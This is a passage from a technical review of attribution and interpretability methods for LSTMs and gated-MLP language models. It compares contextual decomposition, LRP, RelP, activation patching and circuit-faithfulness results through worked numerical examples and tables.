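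Some of the errors come from the rules rather than the scores. In one negative review, the classifier stopped at "is a great", although the reviewer went on to complain that Hollywood had wasted a great subject. Another reviewer called a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", and the classifier stopped at "mess". The LSTM classified both reviews correctly, so it must have combined these words with their context in a way that a list of phrases can't reproduce.

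### From factors to a phrase and its context

That is the reason for the change in method. Murdoch writes that scores for single words fail to describe the interactions between words, and these are what distinguish an LSTM from a simple linear model. The new method, contextual decomposition, takes a phrase that the user chooses and splits the hidden state at every step into two parts:

hₜ = (part due to the phrase alone) + (part that involves anything else)

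The memory splits in the same way, and the last linear layer then computes each part's contribution to the class score. The additive and multiplicative accounts are still equivalent at the output, although this looks like a move from the multiplicative to the additive one. They differ in how the method handles gates.

Murdoch and colleagues first write each gate and each signal as a sum of terms from the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the rest of that state, and the bias. Because σ and tanh are nonlinear, they then credit each term with its average effect over all orders of adding the terms, as the Shapley value does. This improves on the earlier scores, which always add words in reading order. If two words each add 2 to the cell in the example above, the cell-decomposition score gives the first a factor of 18.0 and the second a factor of 1.11, because tanh is nearly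 flat after the first is added. Averaging each word's effect on tanh over both orders would give each a factor of 4.48.

They then multiply out the brackets. They assign a product of two terms to the phrase if both terms come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is a bias. They assign all other products to the remainder, including those that mix the phrase with its context.

The running example illustrates this, although an LSTM's gate can't exceed 1. In the earlier table of feature pairs, A's own term was 12, the mixed terms were 4 and 6, and B's own term was 2. If A is the phrase and B is the context, contextual decomposition gives the phrase 12 and the remainder 12. If the user picks B as the phrase instead, it gets 2. The two phrase scores add up to 14 out of a total of 24, and the other 10 is the interaction, which one can recover by subtracting both scores from the score for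 the whole text. But if what B added comes from biases instead of other words, the phrase gets 12 + 4 + 6 = 22. The biases serve as the baseline, so the score depends on where the network stores its usual values.

The method also gives a sensible account of the erased memory. Suppose the bias alone would hold the forget gate at 0.9, and the second word lowers it to 0.1. In units of the memory cell, the method assigns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the first word alone, 0 to the second alone, and 0.2 to the two together, so the interaction is −1.6. Neither set of single-word factors could represent that the second word matters only because of the first.

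Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate, because doing so didn't improve their results. Their method therefore gives a word no credit for any effect it has through that gate.

### Negation and phrases that disagree with their context

Negation is a good test of whether a method can find interactions. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks". To measure the interaction, they scored the whole phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. Suppose "not" scores −1, "good" scores 2 and "not good" scores −2. The interaction is then −3. If "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores 1, the interaction is +4.

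The interactions from the trained LSTM separated in this way, with "isn't a bad film" on one side and "isn't very interesting" on the other. Most lay towards the edges of the distribution of all word interactions. Leaving words out and measuring the change instead gave two groups that overlapped around zero. The evidence is a plot of the scores, without an error rate, but the separation is clear.

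One would expect the sign to change with the other word if the network multiplies the sentiment of a phrase by a negative number. This product would be inside the class score, one level below the factors of Murdoch and Szlam. Their factors are always positive, and no fixed factor for "not" can lower the odds of a positive review before "good" and raise them before "bad". A ratio of −1 would describe the effect better, but it has no logarithm. The test doesn't show that the LSTM multiplies, though, since a threshold could produce the same interactions.

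Murdoch and colleagues also tested phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods score "favorite" as neutral or negative. In a larger test on the Treebank, they collected phrases that make up one to two thirds of a review and have the opposite sentiment to the whole review, then measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. They also checked how closely each method's scores for single words matched the coefficients of a logistic regression.

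| Method | Separation of opposing phrases | Correlation, Treebank | Correlation, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Leaving words out | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The correlations are weak evidence about interactions, and the old factors score slightly higher on Yelp. Contextual decomposition separates phrases much better, but the test favours it by design. The test assumes that a positive phrase should have a positive score even in a negative review. This is right if the score is meant to measure the phrase on its own, as it does in contextual decomposition, which moves every mixed term to the remainder. It can be wrong if the score is meant to measure the phrase's effect in that particular review. Removing "favorite" from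 a complaint may make the complaint weaker, and then a negative score is correct. In the running example, the first measure corresponds to raising the gate while the signal is still at 2, and the second to lowering it once the signal is at 8.

### Pointing at the right word

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduced two tests from outside this line of work. In the hybrid-document test, a network classifies a text made of ten random sentences from different documents. The test checks whether the highest-scoring word comes from a document of the predicted class. In the agreement test, a network predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural, and the test checks whether the highest-scoring word is the verb's subject. This test needs no broken or artificial sentences, and the subject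 can be far from the verb.

Poerner and colleagues use the signal-take-all rule for LRP and DeepLIFT, treating each gate as a fixed weight. They didn't test the half rule or any other way of giving gates a share. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's top word was a correct one, for LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler kind of gated recurrent network).

| Method | LSTM: Yelp | LSTM: newsgroups | LSTM: subject | GRU: Yelp | GRU: newsgroups | GRU: subject |
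|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates as weights | 91 | 79 | 86 | 92 | 82 | 90 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 94 | 78 | 85 | 91 | 82 | 91 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 | 79 | 75 | 84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 | 84 | 81 | 90 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 | 88 | 79 | 81 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 | 94 | 85 | 62 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 | 69 | 20 | 27 |

LIMSSE, their own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on random snippets of up to six words. It does best or nearly best on hybrid documents, but on agreement it does no better than always choosing the last word before the verb, which is the subject about 66% of the time. Its snippets are too short to contain many of the subject-verb dependencies.

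On LSTMs, the cell-decomposition score is within 2 points of LRP in all three columns. The two methods are similar in that both follow the signal through the memory and assign no relevance to the gates. Their results differ more on GRUs, most clearly on a small set of newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. On GRUs, LRP's top-ranked word was one of the marked words in 85% of these posts, compared with 54% for cell decomposition. On LSTMs, the figures were 74% for LRP and 72% for cell decomposition.

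The proxy test exposed a real gap in cell decomposition. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the method misses information that doesn't travel along the additive route through the memory. The content added at each word depends on the previous hidden state as well as on the word. If the fifth word triggers an update that mostly repeats information from the second, cell decomposition credits the fifth word, while LRP passes the credit back to the second. This happens more often in a GRU because it may reorganise its memory abruptly.

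Pointing tests use only the highest-scoring word. Poerner and colleagues present cell decomposition as a set of additive contributions to the class score, whereas Murdoch and Szlam presented it as a set of factors. The factors are the exponentials of the contributions, and exponentiation preserves order, so both versions pick the same word and get the same result. Pointing tests therefore can't distinguish between additive and multiplicative accounts of this kind. They also can't check the size of a score or whether the scores of other words make sense. The cell-decomposition score ties for the best result on LSTM agreement, yet it failed completely to separate opposing phrases.

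Poerner and colleagues admit that their ground truth is imperfect. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" reasonably suggests a plural verb. They argue that these flaws affect the absolute figures more than the comparisons between methods. That seems right if the errors don't favour one method, which is hard to know.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, assumes that the scores are accurate and uses them to evaluate the network. The scores again come from LRP with gates treated as weights. The earlier agreement test did the reverse, assuming that the network relies on the subject and using this to evaluate the scores. A low result in either test could therefore mean that either the scores or the network is at fault.

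The network and the scoring method can also both be working correctly when the subject does not score highest. After phrases like "The farmers smile and", the LSTM chose the right verb form in 99% of cases, but the subject scored highest in only 25%. The first verb and the word "and" received high scores. Hao points out that verbs joined by "and" share a subject, so "smile" indicates the number of the next verb as well as "farmers" does. The test would count this as a failure of the scoring method.

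The word "the" carries no information about number, but it often gets as much credit as the noun after it. Hao found that the credit of the two words together is roughly 0.29 times the noun's credit plus 0.64. If a noun has a credit of 10, "the" therefore gets about −6.5. Hao interprets this as "the" scaling the noun's contribution down to about 0.3 of its size. In an additive score, such a multiplier can only appear as a large amount of opposite sign that changes with every noun. Some of the pattern may come from LRP, though, because its shares become large and opposite in sign whenever the terms of a sum nearly cancel.

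## Interventions on trained language models

Hao's multiplier for "the" comes from scores alone, so it may reflect the scoring method as much as the network. A more direct check is to change an activation inside a trained model, run the model again and compare the measured effect with the predicted one. This works even if nobody knows the true contributions. But the effect depends on the intervention: in the running example, the gate's effect is 16 if only the gate returns to its baseline and 4 if only the gate leaves its baseline. An experiment can therefore test a score only as a prediction of the effect of the specific change made.

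### Predicting single patches

RelP scores an activation by multiplying its change between two prompts by a derivative from a copy of the network in which some quantities stay constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of "John and Mary" prompts. The second prompt in each pair swaps the giver and the receiver, which reverses the right answer. They copied activations from the second run into the first, measured the change in the logit difference, and correlated this change with the scores from RelP and plain attribution patching ("gradient" in the table).

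| Model | Gated MLP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention output: gradient | Attention output: RelP | MLP output: gradient | MLP output: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | no | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | no | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | no | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
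| Pythia-70M | no | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP's improvement over plain gradients is large for MLP outputs and mostly small for attention outputs, where plain gradients already did well in six of the eight models. In GPT-2 Small, much of the gradient's failure occurs at the first MLP, which works like an extension of the token embedding. Results from the smaller models may not generalize to larger ones. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's scores have a correlation of 0.622 with the measured effects, so they account for only about 39% of the variation.

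The half rule can't explain the gains in the five models without gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also did not freeze the attention weights in these experiments, so those gains must come from RelP's treatment of normalisation and activation functions.

Correlation also can't test completeness, because doubling every score would double their sum but leave the correlation unchanged. The experiment supports using additive scores to rank components for patching one at a time. It gives no evidence on whether a product inside a component should be described by additive shares or multiplicative factors.

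### Circuits of gated neurons

Other experiments change many activations at once. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that should reproduce a behaviour when all other units are fixed at their average values. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

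Arora and colleagues use as neurons the products h = g × s, taken before the MLP's last linear layer. Earlier studies had often used the entries of the MLP's output instead. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. Each output entry is a weighted sum over every neuron in the layer, so the effect of an important neuron is spread over all the entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are better units because the network applies its nonlinearity to each of them separately.

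With scores from Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference with a tenth as many backward passes. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. This version of RelP freezes the attention weights and also applies the half rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change.

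In an earlier test on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model without gates, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP was about as good as Integrated Gradients for circuits of autoencoder features and better for circuits of neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness:

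faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, M the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with all units ablated. The paper's second measure, completeness, is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. When the paper justifies the half rule, it instead uses "completeness" in this report's sense, meaning that contributions sum to the output. A circuit can meet the first criterion even if its scores don't meet the second.

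The two circuit measures happen to test for interactions. If we treat the running example as a model with two units and the gate as the circuit, ablating the signal gives an output of 6, so the gate's faithfulness is (6 − 2)/22 = 0.18. Ablating the gate gives an output of 8, so the faithfulness of the rest is (8 − 2)/22 = 0.27. These add up to only 0.45 because both ablations remove the interaction of 12. If the circuit and the rest did not interact, the two numbers would add up to 1.

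For the circuit of 200 neurons, the two measures are close to 1 and 0. The circuit and everything outside it therefore have almost no net interaction on this task, so their effects add. Inside the circuit, though, neurons may still multiply one another's effects through later gates. The result supports a sum in which each term is a whole gated neuron. This sum doesn't require dividing credit for a neuron's product between its factors, which is necessary only when tracing credit further back.

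The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible connections, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of 80%. Counting only the direct effect of one neuron on another worked better than including effects that pass through neurons in between.

Researchers also multiplied neurons' activations by chosen numbers. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. For the Dallas question, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups by meaning, and rescaling any group except one changed the answer. These results aren't evidence for factors, even though the intervention is a multiplication, because doubling a neuron's activation h has the same effect as doubling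 its gate or its signal and so can't separate the two. The immediate effect of doubling h is only to add a second copy of the neuron's term to the residual stream.

RelP's advantage disappears on a benchmark where circuits are built from much larger units, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The benchmark score is the distance between faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuits of all sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect.

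| Task | RelP | Plain gradient patching | Integrated Gradients along the input path |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A random choice of components scores 0.74. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but on average it ties with plain gradients, which take just as little compute. They also report the best of several RelP variants, which tends to make RelP look better than it is. Better predictions of single patches apparently don't always lead to better circuits. This is plausible because a circuit depends only on which components are selected, and the test ablates all the others together.

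### Does the half rule help?

Running RelP on a gated model with and without the half rule, and changing nothing else, would show how much the rule contributes to RelP's success. Neither RelP study reports this test for Qwen2, Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. The correlations above allow only a rough comparison between gated models and others. For the residual stream, RelP improved the correlation by 0.24 to 0.38 in the three gated models and by 0.11 to 0.22 in the others. For MLP outputs, it improved the correlation by 0.04 to 0.26 in the gated models and by 0.44 to 0.95 in the others. The two groups differ in much more than their gates, so both patterns are weak evidence about the rule's effect.

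Whether the gradient or the half rule better predicts the effect of a patch seems to depend on the size of the change. If a patch lowers the gate and the signal by the same fraction f of their values, their product falls by 2f − f² of its value. The gradient predicts a fall of 2f, and the half rule predicts a fall of f.

| Fraction removed from each factor | Real fall | Gradient | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
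| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

For small changes, the gradient is nearly exact and the half rule is off by half. The half rule is more accurate than the gradient once the patch removes more than half of each factor. If the patch changes only one factor, the gradient is exact for a change of any size, so the half rule can do better only for activations that feed both factors.

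*MambaLRP* gives a more direct comparison for Mamba models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues evaluated their full set of rules on language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on an image model. The text tasks covered film reviews, emotions in tweets, medical occupations in short biographies, and whether one sentence follows from another. They report that their rules produced much better explanations than Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and attention-based methods.

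They also plotted the sum of each input's scores against the model's output. The sums from gradient times input were far from the output, while those from their method were close, with biases accounting for the remaining difference. Signal-take-all would also pass this test, so the relevant evidence is that the half rule did better than freezing one factor. That comparison supports giving both factors some credit, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount or rule out that a method with separate scores for pairs would do better.

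Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the split of a neuron's credit adjustable, giving a share p to the signal and 1 − p to the gate. Setting p to 1 gives the signal-take-all rule, 0.5 splits the credit equally, and 0 gives it all to the gate. They likewise divide credit in attention, with one share for the values and the other for the queries and keys together. One of their sweeps of p varies the MLP's split while keeping attention fixed.

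Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores on factual prompts by removing the highest-scoring tokens or components, or by keeping only those, and measuring the probability of the right answer. Scores for input tokens worked best when 50% to 70% of the credit went to the signal and the values, compared with only about 20% for heads and neurons. They concluded that the importance of individual components depends heavily on gates and attention weights, and chose 50% as a compromise.

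The discussion covers the sweeps together, so the preference for 20% could come from attention rather than from gated MLPs. But the best split changed with the kind of unit scored, which is a problem for any fixed rule. An additive account can still be useful, but its shares look like settings tuned for a test.

With the equal split, Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On 200 "John and Mary" prompts, the correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same under both methods. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads that have almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise. They warn that their scores may be less accurate where components interact strongly, because the method leaves out second-order terms.

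### Separating the gate from the signal

Comparing two inputs to a trained model can show how much of the difference in a neuron's product comes from each factor. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) makes this comparison with pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." in 14 models from six families, each with up to about 3 billion parameters.

Vicidomini finds the direction along which the residual streams of true and false sentences differ most at the final full stop, and measures a block's effect by how far its output moves the two kinds of sentence apart along that direction. Attention generally has the larger effect in the middle layers, where the direction best separates true from false. One block later, the MLP has the opposite effect, moving true and false sentences closer together.

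For the gated MLP, Vicidomini divides this push exactly between the gate and the signal. Each factor's share is its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's two values, which is the Shapley value with the false sentence as the baseline. Vicidomini reports that the push against the truth comes from the signal, not the gate.

That is a claim about differences between the two sentences. Suppose the gate is 3 for both sentences and the signal is 2 for one and 8 for the other. The product changes from 6 to 24, and the signal gets credit for all 18 units, although the gate makes the change three times as large as it would be with a gate of 1. Ratios also credit the signal, which changes by a factor of 4 while the gate changes by a factor of 1. The sentences in a pair differ in only one word, so it wouldn't be surprising if many gates hardly changed. The push is also a sum over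 thousands of neurons, so large positive and negative gate terms can cancel.

Freezing a factor would be a more direct test, but the result depends on the value at which it is frozen. In the running example, the signal's rise adds three times as much with the gate frozen at 3 as with it frozen at 1, and Vicidomini's split gives the average of the two amounts. Any report of how many times larger the signal's effect is should therefore include the gate's frozen value.

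Vicidomini intervened on the MLP's output as a whole. Removing its component along the truth direction made true and false sentences easier to separate in 17 of 18 cases, while removing a random direction changed nothing. This is good evidence that the component along the truth direction makes the sentences harder to separate, but it can't show which factor produces that component.

The direction also captures only part of what the models represent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it ranks a true statement above a false one 79% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that uses the whole vector. The study is a single-author preprint on one kind of effect, so it gives modest support to a sum with separate entries for the gate and the signal but doesn't establish a general preference for signal-take-all.

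### When first-order scores fail

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes along a straight line as an activation moves to its patched value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the real effect of a patch as

effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where M is the output measure, δ the change in the activation, ∇M the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the attribution-patching score. The second term is the error that bending causes, and the remainder collects everything of third order and above.

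The gated neuron from the earlier example illustrates what the second term measures. Removing feature A lowers the gate from 3 to 1 and the signal from 8 to 2.

| Method | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −34 |
| Half rule | −17 |
| Gradient with second-order term | −34 + 12 = −22 |
| Actual change | −22 |

The correction of 12 equals the interaction between A's effect on the gate and its effect on the signal. It leaves no error here because a product of two sums has no third-order term.

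Zhang and Wang decide when to distrust a first-order score by computing a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order term. For feature A, this is 12/34 = 0.35. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the first-order score. Suppose a patch changes the gate from 3 to −3 and the signal from 8 to −8. The gradient predicts a fall of 96, but the product is 24 both before and after the patch, so the real effect is zero. The second-order term is +96, so the reliability score is 1.

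Zhang and Wang found that, in language models, most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch. Correcting a neuron's score using only the curvature of its own activation function made the score less accurate, with errors above 750%, because the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. This fits the RelP results, in which linearising every normalisation and activation function on the way to the output helped even without gates.

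The correction computes the second term without building the whole matrix H, and takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. If the patch is large, the remainder matters too, so the method divides the change into K equal steps and applies the correction at each. In theory, the bound on the remainder then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The tests covered five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, and used both random replacement tokens and swapped names.

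Zhang and Wang compared a correction to gradient scores with Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and a method called GIM. The best result was on Llama 3.1 8B, where five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. On smaller models, the correction matched or beat Integrated Gradients with the same amount of computation. In the hardest setting, it was more accurate with less than a third of the computation. It also recovered more of the known attention heads in the "John and Mary" task and in the task that asks for a later year. Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component with plain gradients first, then correcting only those with a poor reliability score. A comparison with RelP would be useful, since RelP also improves on gradients and needs less computation.

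These results support reporting a term for pairs of components, which the method doesn't do. It adds each component's own second-order term to that component's score, so the score better predicts the effect of patching that component alone. If one treats the gate and the signal as two components, neither score needs correcting, because their own second-order terms are zero. But the sum of the two scores overstates the effect of patching both by 12, because of the interaction between them. Zhang and Wang note that computing interaction terms for all pairs would take a number of computations that grows with the square of the number of components. They omit these terms because most circuit-finding tools rank components one at a time.

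### From one example to another

A contribution measured on one prompt is of limited use if it changes on the next prompt of the same kind. Li and Subramani measured how often this happens in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all of which have gated MLPs. They used six tasks with 1,000 examples each and, for every example, extracted a circuit made up of the highest-scoring 10% of units. They then calculated what share of each circuit's units appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

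| Unit | Integrated Gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable across examples, but they are not specific to a task. With Integrated Gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. In circuits of neurons, ablating the neurons that recur across examples hurts their own task much more than other tasks, but those neurons are a small part of each example's circuit.

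This need not contradict Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons. A tenth of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000, so the 4.5% of those that recur still number about 1,000 to 1,600. Arora and colleagues also averaged scores over sentences built from the same template, which favours neurons that matter every time. Their circuit reflects what those sentences have in common and may leave out much of what the model does on any one of them.

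In this comparison, changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the circuits from Integrated Gradients and RelP shared only 23% of the heads and blocks that appeared in either, while the circuits that Integrated Gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. The two methods treat gates, attention and normalisation differently, so one can't attribute their disagreement to the half rule alone. Whatever the cause, a claim that a component belongs to a task's circuit needs to name the attribution method.

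Li and Subramani discuss shared MLP blocks and neurons with several unrelated roles as possible reasons for these patterns. Additive scores could add to the instability among neurons, because a gate's Shapley value depends on how much its signal changes. With a fixed cutoff, a gate that triples on two prompts could be included in the circuit for one and left out for the other. It is not known whether ratios would recur more reliably, and these circuits can't be used to find out because they treat each neuron's product of gate and signal as one unit.
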